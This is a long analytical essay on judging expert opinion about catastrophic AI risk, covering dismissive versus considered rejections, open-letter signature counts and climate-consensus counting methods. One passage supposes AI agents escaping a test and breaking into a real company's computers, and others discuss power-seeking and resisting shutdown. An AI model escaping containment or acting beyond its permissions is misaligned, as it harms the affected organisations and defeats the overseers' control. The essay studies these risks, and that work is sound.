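The reason a researcher gives for rejecting an argument can help others tell whether the researcher considered it or dismissed it unexamined. Someone who identifies a particular step as wrong has probably examined the argument, whereas a reason that would apply to almost any alarming argument probably comes from a general habit of screening out such arguments.

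In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he thought the problem was too distant to work on. That is an opinion about priorities, and a person could share it while thinking extinction fairly likely in the end. Many people have nonetheless quoted his remark as a denial that AI is dangerous.

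The comparison also leaves out the main reason people give for working on the problem early, which is that a powerful misaligned system may be impossible to correct once it exists. People on Mars could deal with overcrowding when it happened. Ng didn't explain in his remark why the argument for early work is wrong, so by itself the remark is closer to a dismissal than to a considered rejection. In 2023 he discussed the risks with Geoffrey Hinton, who was worried about them, and remained sceptical. His later scepticism is better evidence than the Mars remark, although people quote the remark far more often.

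Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said that humans evolved that desire, and that machines wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in.

Stuart Russell answered LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook. He appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that even a robot with no survival instinct has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that competent designers would build safeguards into a machine's objectives and change those objectives if it behaved badly. The two sides disagree about whether designers could do so reliably. LeCun may be wrong, but his rejection is a considered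 one, because he had heard the argument, named the step he rejected and responded to an objection.

Less famous researchers gave their reasons in Field's survey when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that current methods won't lead to general AI. Another said that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Both answers deny a step of the argument, though a sentence in a survey can't show how much thought went into it. A third named the idea, found in many films, that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans. That researcher may be right about this scenario, but the argument from power-seeking doesn't require machines to be conscious.

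Field also asked what people found implausible in the text they had just read. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that trends can't predict the future, or else he would be rich from the stock market. This is a clear example of a general filter, since it would also rule out a correct forecast of next year's computer prices. Field published only a selection of the answers, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reason is.

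### When new evidence raises the cost of not looking

Some researchers ignore AI risk because they distrust abstract arguments. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach from a philosophical one. People who take the engineering approach worry about problems that existing systems already have or that are likely to get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach consider very advanced systems and are willing to use far-fetched thought experiments. The engineering approach is a sensible way to screen arguments, but someone who relies on it won't accept even a sound argument about a new kind of system until some existing system begins to show the problem.

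Suppose an engineer of this sort gave the arguments a 1% chance of being sound in 2015. In 2026 she hears that AI agents have escaped from a test and broken into a real company's computers. If she thinks such an incident is five times as likely if the arguments are sound as if they aren't, her estimate should rise to nearly 5%. Studying the arguments still takes a week, but the expected loss from not studying them is now about five times as large.

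She may think the ratio should be lower than five. Perhaps the test was badly set up and the agents were only doing what it rewarded, in which case the incident would be better evidence of careless testing than of a drive for power. If people soon stopped the agents, the incident also wouldn't show that AI could permanently disempower humanity. But it would bear directly on two claims in Field's survey, that future AIs will be mere tools and that we can always turn them off.

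How much the news should matter to a researcher also depends on what she could do about it. Noor, who works on speech recognition, might read for a week and change nothing about her work. Carl trains large models, and after a week of reading he might decide to tighten the security of his next test.

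## What does a signature on an open letter show?

LeCun gave his reasons for rejecting the argument about power-seeking, so others can judge how much thought went into them. People who sign an open letter usually give no reasons. Journalists and campaigners still cite the number of signatures as a measure of how worried the experts are.

The number of signatures on an open letter is harder to interpret than a survey result. AI Impacts reports how many researchers it invited to its survey, so anyone can work out how many didn't reply. With a letter, usually nobody knows how many people saw the text, or how many read it and decided against signing, so nobody can calculate what percentage signed.

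Suppose 40 of a company's 1,000 employees sign a statement. Perhaps 400 agree with it and a tenth of them signed, or perhaps only 50 agree and four fifths of them signed. Both cases produce the same list, which shows only that at least 40 employees were willing to sign.

The organisers also influence how many people sign. They can choose a wording that many people will accept, and they often approach people they know or people whose names will persuade others. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, contacted hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before it published its best-known letter.

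### Four statements about AI

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which most people call the pause letter, in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, followed in May. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

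| Statement | Request | Signatures | Checks on the names | The least a signer has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | All AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | False names at first, then a stricter process | A pause would be better than carrying on, for whatever reason |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures | Email confirmation or personal contact | The risk is high enough to deserve priority |
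| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the page | An address for reporting errors | Superintelligence should wait, for whatever reason |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI development | 1,134 at launch | Employers listed, but nearly a quarter of signers anonymous | It would be useful to have such tools, even if nobody ever needs them |

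In the pause letter, the institute listed several dangers, including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. A person could sign because of any one of them. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at launch, and Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months. The institute's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because the institute removed names it couldn't confirm. It says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people maliciously added false names after somebody shared the letter too early. It also says most signers had no part in drafting the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign.

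The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Its request is the only one of the four to mention extinction. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could justify signing, though, since that means eight million expected deaths, more than the official death toll of Covid-19. A signer could also be thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus, and have no opinion on whether AI systems would seek power.

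The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the strongest demand, a ban, but people can support a ban for many reasons. The institute's introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could also sign, since they would lose nothing under a ban. If a government adopted the statement, someone would have to decide when there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and whether to count scientists who had never considered the question.

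At the launch, the Future of Life Institute quoted Prince Harry among the signers, and 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures on the statement's site came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. So neither the launch total nor the site's total is a count of AI researchers. A poll by the organisers is better evidence of what the general public thinks. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. A similar poll of AI researchers would be more informative than thousands of extra signatures.

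### How *Pacing the Frontier* won wide support

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. But Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) more accurately described the request as one for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

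In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks the organisers said about as much as they could without losing signers. They separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one and didn't spell out how bad the danger might be, so people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dislikes this vagueness. In a response Mowshowitz quotes, he suspects "emerging risks" will make readers think of today's security failures, while signers have the end of humanity in mind.

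Mowshowitz also claims the letter unmistakably shows that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next". That doesn't follow if they could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. Some signers clearly are frightened, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to survive it. His colleague Dean Ball, however, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

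akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the launch list. It contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, only 70 of whom left a comment, so the other 94% might agree with Gao, with Ball or with neither. The list includes Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the power-seeking argument Thorstad examined, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. It also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The organisers described the signers as employees of AI companies, which is accurate, but anyone who cites the list as 1,134 AI researchers is overcounting.

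Unlike with most open letters, the share of people who signed this one can be roughly estimated, because each company's approximate number of employees is known. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three combined. The Google DeepMind figure is probably a little too high, since some of the signers work elsewhere in Google.

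Anthropic's employees signed at about five times the rate of Google's. They may be more worried, but signing probably felt safer at Anthropic because its chief executive had signed and the company supported the statement. The organisers may also have known more people there.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signer at MIT, where they wrote the study for a course. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. The study had not been peer-reviewed, and 37 people are a tiny fraction of the signers, but the interviews show how little we can learn from a count of names.

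Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

These people signed mainly to draw attention to the problems that worried them. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to push regulators to act or make the public take notice. Baeza-Yates saw that the letter could have an impact because of its main signatories. If others reasoned the same way, a few famous names may have brought in many of the rest, and the signatures would not be independent evidence.

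The signers' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, weapons and lost jobs. Struckman and Kupiec are less clear about how many feared extinction. They write "Nor did a large majority" before a quotation about envisioning an apocalypse, which could mean that most signers didn't envision one or that only a small majority did. They more likely mean that most didn't, because they later say that a few signers shared the letter's focus on existential risk while many were far more preoccupied with current problems.

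James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few who worried most about existential risk. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), explained that a system may maximise its specified objective in a way its designers didn't want or foresee. He had plainly thought about part of the case for AI risk.

### People who didn't sign

LeCun said that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, wrote in *Time* that he hadn't signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the letter drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, although its first reference is to a paper by Bender, Gebru and others. A count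 that treated all non-signers as unworried would put Yudkowsky in the same group as LeCun.

People also reject one statement and sign another. Ball criticised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025 as too vague to turn into policy, but he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman isn't among the prominent signers listed at the top of the *Pacing the Frontier* site, though according to Gold, he said on a podcast the day the statement appeared that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

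The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later the company published its position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about misuse but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models. Someone who knew only that the signature was missing might have concluded that the company wanted a ban.

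Some people may want to sign but feel unable to. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about the right to criticise their companies. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signers complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns.

Most people who don't sign an open letter never explain why, and we can infer very little about their views from their silence. Suppose half of a company's employees agree with a statement, 8% of those who agree sign it, and nobody else does. Then only 4% of all employees sign, and learning that a particular employee hasn't signed should lower the probability that she agrees only from 50% to 48%.

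### Long lists from small minorities

A large number of signatures can come from a very small part of a profession. Since 1998 the organisers of the Oregon Petition have collected signatures from more than 31,000 Americans for the claim that there is no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. More than ten million Americans had earned such a degree since 1970, so the signers were about 0.3% of those who qualified. By the organisers' count, 39 of the signers were climatologists.

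In 2001, *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 from the petition's roughly 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and managed to identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died and five didn't reply. A signature shows that someone was willing to sign on one day, and it stays on the list even if they change their mind.

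The National Center for Science Education made fun of such lists with Project Steve. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, published the names of about a hundred scientists who were sceptical of Darwinian evolution. The center replied in 2003 with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. It began with 220 signers. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so roughly 22,000 scientists would probably have signed if the center had approached scientists with other names in the same way.

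The joke contains a good idea for measuring opinion, because a person's first name has almost nothing to do with their view of evolution. To find out how many AI researchers support a statement, somebody could send it to every researcher whose surname begins with a particular letter, and publish the number who declined or didn't answer alongside the signatures, so that readers could calculate what share of those asked had signed.

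About 4% of staff at the three AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That is a far larger share than the Oregon Petition got, but a low share doesn't prove that everyone else disagrees. We know that the Oregon signers hold a minority view among climate scientists only because other researchers have examined climate papers and surveyed climate scientists.

### Interviews with laboratory staff

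Interviews can reveal opinions that a signature leaves out. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it has published 12 of them, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high.

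Nanda had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said publicly then that AI was moving very fast and that having the option to change the pace was obviously good. Nobody could have inferred from this that he gave extinction at least a 10% chance. He also told Palisade that he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, so his staying doesn't show that he thinks AI is safe.

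Palisade's staff say in their FAQ that the sample isn't representative. They approached people through their contacts, the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, who accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but not how common such worry is. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind also invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. She and Nanda both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so adding the interviews to the signatures would count them twice.

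### The cost of signing

A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a statement. It is better evidence of sincerity when signing could damage the person's reputation or career. A senior scientist who signs a statement about extinction may annoy her employer and seem like a crank to some colleagues, so she is unlikely to sign if she thinks the claim is absurd.

Signing an open letter becomes less risky as more people sign. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that others know it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. If a statement succeeds in this, later signers risk less than the first ones did, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction. The 267 anonymous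 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* risked even less. At Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, some employees may even have found it awkward not to sign.

Signing a letter despite the risk still doesn't show that a person has examined the arguments. The signer who hadn't finished reading the pause letter took much the same risk as Barto.

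## How did climate consensus studies treat "no position", and does the precedent fit AI?

Most papers about global warming don't discuss its cause, just as most people who see an open letter never sign it. Since 2013, researchers who measure agreement on climate change have argued about how to count those papers. They have used the same 11,944 abstracts to conclude that 0.3%, 97.1% or more than 99% of the literature supports the claim that humans are warming the planet.

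The best-known figure for climate consensus, 97.1%, leaves out every abstract without a position. Someone could cite this as a precedent for leaving out AI researchers without a view, but whether it applies depends on why the climate papers didn't state a position.

### How 32.6% became 97.1%

John Cook, who founded the website Skeptical Science to answer doubts about climate science, and eight colleagues published this count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). They searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 of them. Two volunteers rated each abstract's position on human-caused warming without seeing who wrote it or which journal published it. They disagreed about a third of the time at first, and 16% of the time after comparing notes. Another person settled the remaining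 disagreements.

*Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) gives the number of abstracts at each level of the scale.

| Level | What the abstract contains | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | An explicit statement that humans are causing warming, without saying how much | 922 |
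| 3 | An assumption that humans are causing it, for example that storing carbon in soil would help | 2,910 |
| 4a | Nothing about the cause | 7,930 |
| 4b | A statement that the human role is uncertain | 40 |
| 5 | A suggestion that humans have had little effect | 54 |
| 6 | An explicit denial or minimising of the human role, without a number | 15 |
| 7 | An explicit statement that humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

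The first three levels are endorsements and make up 32.6% of the abstracts. Rejections make up 0.7% and uncertain abstracts 0.3%, while 66.4% take no position. Cook and colleagues excluded the 7,930 abstracts with no position and divided the 3,896 endorsements by the remaining 4,014, which gave 97.1%.

The 40 uncertain abstracts stayed in the total. They express suspended judgment, whereas a silent abstract may come from someone with a firm opinion and no reason to mention it. The team separated uncertain abstracts from silent ones late in the project, by rereading a random 1,000 of the 7,970 abstracts at level 4. They found five uncertain ones and from that estimated 40 in all. The economist Richard Tol complains in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the uncertain category may have been an afterthought.

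The estimate is also imprecise because it is scaled up from only five. The true total could easily be anywhere from 13 to 93, which would put agreement between 95.8% and 97.7%. This range hardly matters for climate papers, because so few express uncertainty. Far more AI researchers may be undecided about extinction, so including or excluding them could change a count a great deal.

Soon after the study came out, a post on Barack Obama's Twitter account said that 97% of scientists agreed that climate change was real, man-made and dangerous. The volunteers had rated abstracts rather than scientists, and their scale did not cover danger.

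### What authors found in their own papers

An abstract may leave out a position that appears in the full paper. To check for this, Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale. About 14% replied, and they rated 2,142 papers.

| Position | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
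| No position or undecided | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Rejects it | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |

When an abstract took no position on human-caused warming, authors reported that the full paper endorsed it more than half the time. Of all the papers that authors said took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same percentage as for the abstracts.

That total includes papers whose abstracts already contained a position, so it could hide a difference among the rest, but the published figures are detailed enough to check. According to the 2014 reply, authors rated 1.4% of the papers with endorsing abstracts as rejections, or about 11 papers. At most 12 more rejections came from papers whose abstracts the volunteers had also rated as rejections. So between 16 and 28 of the 39 rejecting papers must have had silent or undecided abstracts. About 720 papers with such abstracts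 were endorsements. So when the full paper had a position that the abstract lacked, that position was an endorsement 96% to 98% of the time.

This is good evidence that leaving out abstracts that took no position barely distorted the result, provided the authors who replied were similar to those who didn't. Individual ratings were also unreliable. Tol points out that 63% of the authors' ratings differed from the volunteers', although only 0.7% of papers moved between endorsement and rejection.

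The invitation to the check specified that authors should report only what each paper endorsed or rejected, not their personal opinion. A third of the papers still had no position, and the replies don't show what the people who wrote those papers believed.

### Rival rules for the same abstracts

Other researchers have drawn very different totals from Cook's data. Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, count as agreement only abstracts stating that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. They judged that 23 of the 64 abstracts at level 1 didn't belong there, which leaves 41. The geochemist James Powell (2015), in *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous*, counts every paper as agreement unless it explicitly rejects human-caused warming.

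| Rule | Counted as agreeing | Out of | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only explicit statements that humans caused most of the warming (Legates) | 41 | 11,944 | 0.3% |
| Any endorsement, with silent abstracts in the total | 3,896 | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Any endorsement, with silent abstracts left out (Cook) | 3,896 | 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Everything except explicit rejections (Powell) | 11,920 | 11,944 | 99.8% |

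The 0.3% accurately describes what people put in abstracts, but it is a very poor measure of disagreement. Under the same strict rule, only nine abstracts, less than 0.1% of the total, state that humans caused less than half of the warming. Among abstracts that put the human share above or below half, 41 put it above and 9 put it below. That is 82% agreement, which is lower than 97% and comes from only 50 abstracts.

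Powell objects to Cook's method on the grounds that scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. He read 261 abstracts from the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* and found none that directly endorsed or rejected Darwinian evolution. He says Cook's method would put the agreement among them at zero divided by zero. He also thinks many of the climate abstracts counted as having no position weren't neutral, since 4,528 of them were about the effects of global warming.

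Powell's best example is James Hansen, one of the first scientists to warn the public about global warming. Cook's team put four of Hansen's papers at level 1, six at level 2, six at level 3 and six among those with no position. The ratings differed because the papers covered different subjects, not because Hansen held four different opinions. One subject was a volcanic eruption, and he had no reason to mention carbon dioxide when writing about it.

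Andy Skuce, one of Cook's co-authors, summarised their answer to Powell on Skeptical Science in 2017. He agrees that most people whose abstracts took no position probably accept human-caused warming, but says Powell's argument is circular. Powell assumes nearly universal agreement to count silence as agreement, and the count then shows nearly universal agreement. Powell's rule also misses implicit rejections, which outnumbered explicit ones by 54 to 24.

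To test the comparison with other sciences, Skuce and his colleagues applied a version of Cook's method to 331 geology abstracts from 2015. They counted an uncritical mention of something like sea-floor spreading as an implicit endorsement of plate tectonics. They found that 95 abstracts endorsed the theory, 236 took no position and none rejected it, so Cook's method gives 100% agreement on plate tectonics. Powell is right that silence is normal in a settled science, but the implicit endorsements were enough to produce a sensible answer without guessing what the silence meant.

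Dissenters also write papers that take no position. Roy Spencer, a satellite researcher known for his doubts about human-caused warming, wrote a 2007 paper that Cook's team rated as a rejection, but they found no position in five of his other papers. Powell replied that Spencer was a special case. He may be, but a reader who saw only one abstract by Hansen and one by Spencer, neither of which took a position, could not tell which of them accepted the consensus.

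Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, rated 3,000 randomly chosen abstracts from papers published since 2012. Of the 2,718 that were relevant, four were sceptical and 1,869 had no position. They report a consensus of 99.85% if abstracts with no position count as agreement, and 99.53% if those abstracts are excluded.

Lynas and colleagues prefer to count silence as agreement. They think a researcher who doubted that humans were changing the climate would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of the effects of climate change without mentioning the cause. They also worry that raters have to guess whether an abstract *implies* a position, while a clear rejection is easier to recognise.

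The two percentages are close because neither allows for disagreement among the papers that state no position. If all of those papers were sceptical, agreement would be 31%. *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, a 2023 critique, argues that Lynas and colleagues should have considered such lower bounds. It also claims that many sceptical papers have milder abstracts, which a rater would count as support.

Lynas and colleagues didn't ask authors about their papers, so they can't answer this complaint from their own data. Cook's check offers some support for it, because authors reported three times as many rejections as the volunteers had found in the same papers. But the increase, from 0.6% to 1.8%, is much too small to overturn the consensus.

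### Tol's criticism

Tol accepts that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming, but thinks Cook's study failed to show it. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong. Some abstracts had moved from one level to another when volunteers reconciled their ratings, and Tol assumed that correcting the remaining errors would move abstracts in a similar pattern at every level. With that correction, the consensus fell to 91%.

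Cook and colleagues show in their reply that Tol's calculation creates about 300 rejections that nobody had found. Most abstracts took no position, so applying even a small error rate to them produces many corrections, and Tol's method turned 55% of those corrections into rejections. Only 1.8% of the actual disagreements about such abstracts had ended as rejections. With the observed pattern, the consensus stays within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%. Tol's 91% is therefore a mistake that comes from assigning opinions to papers with no stated position at a rate that the evidence contradicts.

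Tol makes a better point about relevance. Most of the abstracts concern the effects of climate change or ways to reduce emissions. An economist who studies carbon taxes may take human-caused warming for granted without having examined the evidence. Tol therefore says the result shows that climate researchers in general have confidence in the smaller literature on causes. When he leaves out uncertain abstracts, he finds 99.4% agreement across papers on impacts and mitigation, but 92.8% across papers on research methods, basic climate science and past climates.

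So part of the 97.1% comes from unexamined opinions, or at least from people relying on colleagues. Agreement remains very high without them. Tol estimates that up to 10% of the more relevant papers disagree, though this figure includes a further correction for supposed rating errors. The economist's endorsement could be reasonable, since she has good grounds for trusting the specialists, but it adds little independent evidence about what causes warming.

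### Asking climate scientists directly

Skuce wrote on Skeptical Science that Cook's study "wasn't an opinion poll". Several other studies were meant to find out what scientists themselves thought.

Doran and Zimmerman, in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. About 31% of those invited replied, and 82% of the 3,146 respondents said yes. Among climatologists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 said yes. Only 47% of economic geologists, who study things like oil and metal deposits, agreed.

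For *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (2014), Verheggen and colleagues asked people who had worked on various aspects of climate change to estimate what share of recent warming came from greenhouse gases. The 1,868 respondents could also answer that the share was unknown, that they personally didn't know, or something else.

About two thirds of respondents attributed more than half of the warming to greenhouse gases. Leaving out the undetermined answers raises this to about 85%, so the result changes by nearly 20 percentage points depending on whether people without a position are counted. Some of those people may have agreed that humans were the main cause but been unable to choose between the ranges above 50%. Others may have been undecided about the cause itself.

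Myers and colleagues repeated Doran and Zimmerman's survey for *Consensus revisited* (2021) and asked more clearly whether the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. NASA's *Scientific Consensus* page cites their survey together with Lynas's count of papers.

| Survey | All respondents who agree | Respondents with more expertise who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 climatologists who publish mostly on climate change |
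| Verheggen | About 66% of 1,868, or 85% without undetermined answers | 90% of those with more than ten climate papers |
| Myers | 91% of 2,780 | 98.7% of 153 climate experts, and all 48 of the most published |

In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), Anderegg and colleagues sorted 1,372 researchers into two camps without using a questionnaire. They looked at whether each researcher had contributed to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed public statements for or against its conclusions. According to Skeptical Science's *The 97% consensus on global warming*, the study found that 97–98% of the most actively publishing researchers supported the IPCC's main claims. The study left out researchers who had never contributed or signed anything, so, like an open letter, it can't show what they thought.

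According to Skeptical Science, a 2016 review by Cook and 15 co-authors found 90% to 100% agreement among people with expertise in climate science, and agreement rose with expertise. Some of that rise may come from who chooses to become a climate specialist. The percentages also depend on the question asked. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth says in Carbon Brief's *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress* that very small changes can alter the perceived consensus.

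### When silence can be left out

Leaving out climate papers whose abstracts stated no position was reasonable for three reasons. The question was settled enough that researchers had little need to mention it, Cook's team could ask the scientists who wrote those abstracts what their papers contained, and the answers closely matched the result from the other abstracts. None of these reasons applies easily to AI risk.

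If researchers stop mentioning a claim because everyone accepts it, abstracts that take no position should become more common as agreement grows. Cook and colleagues found that the share of such abstracts rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a shift towards research on impacts could have had the same effect. The main reason to think the question was settled is that the physical evidence and the surveys of specialists agreed.

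AI researchers agree much less about AI risk than climate scientists do about global warming. In the latest AI Impacts round, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The papers that Cook counted as taking no position had also turned up in a search for global warming, whereas a paper on speech recognition probably omits extinction because it is irrelevant to the topic, and the person who wrote it may never have considered the question.

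Suppose somebody rates 10,000 machine learning abstracts and finds that 80 treat extinction from AI as a serious possibility, 20 dismiss it and 9,900 don't mention it. Cook's rule gives 80% agreement that the possibility is serious, while including the 9,900 in the total gives 0.8%. Powell's rule could give either 99.8% agreement that it is serious or 99.2% agreement that it isn't, depending on which view the counter assumes is accepted. The rule works for plate tectonics because geologists' accepted view is well known, but AI researchers have no comparable view that could be assigned to papers that don't mention the risk.

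Cook's rule does no better in this example. The 100 abstracts with a position would come mostly from people who had chosen to write about AI risk, and there would be no evidence that the people who wrote the other 9,900 were divided in the same way.

Asking AI researchers a question is easier than learning what they thought before they were asked. An author who is asked whether her paper assumes human-caused warming can reread it, but Noor, the invented speech researcher who has never thought about extinction, has no earlier opinion to consult. If a form requires a number, she may make one up, and the survey will then record a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it, where she would otherwise have been silent. A useful questionnaire would let her answer that she had never considered the question, and would record this separately from "I have considered it and can't decide", much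 as Cook's team separated silent abstracts from uncertain ones.

There is also no evidence yet that AI researchers who haven't stated a view would divide in the same way as those who have. AI Impacts doesn't know what its nonrespondents think about extinction, and its comparison of people who had thought more and less about advanced AI included only those who replied.

For climate change, reading papers and surveying specialists led to similar conclusions, so an error specific to one method was unlikely to explain the agreement. Different ways of asking about AI have produced results that are much harder to compare. Portfolio notes that the 3% who named existential risk as their main concern in one study neither contradict nor corroborate AI Impacts' 51%.

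The climate studies also had a fairly clear group of specialists to consult. A climatologist who publishes on the causes of warming is an expert on exactly the question in the survey, whereas expertise in machine learning covers only part of the question about extinction from AI.

### How much the missing answers could change

Someone counting opinions can calculate the lowest and highest results that silent people's answers could produce, even without a justified assumption about what those answers would be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data in work such as *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989).

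Cook's abstracts alone are compatible with any level of acceptance of human-caused warming from 32.6% to 99.0%. The low figure would be correct if none of the researchers whose abstracts took no position accepted it, and the high figure if all of them did. Most of that range is implausible for climate change, but ruling it out takes other evidence.

Cook's check with authors shows how a follow-up can narrow the range of possible agreement. For the 2,142 papers that authors rated, the abstracts alone were consistent with agreement from 36.9% to 99.4%. After authors rated the full papers, the range was 62.7% to 98.2%. It was still wide because about a third of the papers took no position in the full text either.

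The same calculation works for a survey with missing replies. If a share *r* of invited people reply and a share *s* of those who reply are worried, then worried people make up at least *rs* of everyone invited, and at most *rs* + (1 − *r*) if everyone who didn't reply is worried. The gap between the two figures is 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the response rate.

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest round replied, and 51% of those who answered the extinction question gave at least a 10% chance. The share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%. The exact counts widen this range slightly, to 4%–96%, because some people replied but skipped the question, and AI Impacts removed others it had invited by mistake.

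The values 5%, 50% and 95% are not equally likely. The true share could be 5% only if every nonrespondent put the chance below 10%, whereas half of the respondents put it at 10% or higher. AI Impacts' checks for bias give some reason to expect a figure nearer the middle. Still, anyone who reports a much narrower range is relying on an assumption about the nine tenths who didn't reply, and should state that assumption alongside the percentage.

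Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% thought a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. If a fifth of respondents took no position, the share of all respondents who would agree if they had to choose could be from 29% to 49%. The range for the whole field is far wider, because about 95% of the researchers who met the survey's publication rule didn't complete it.

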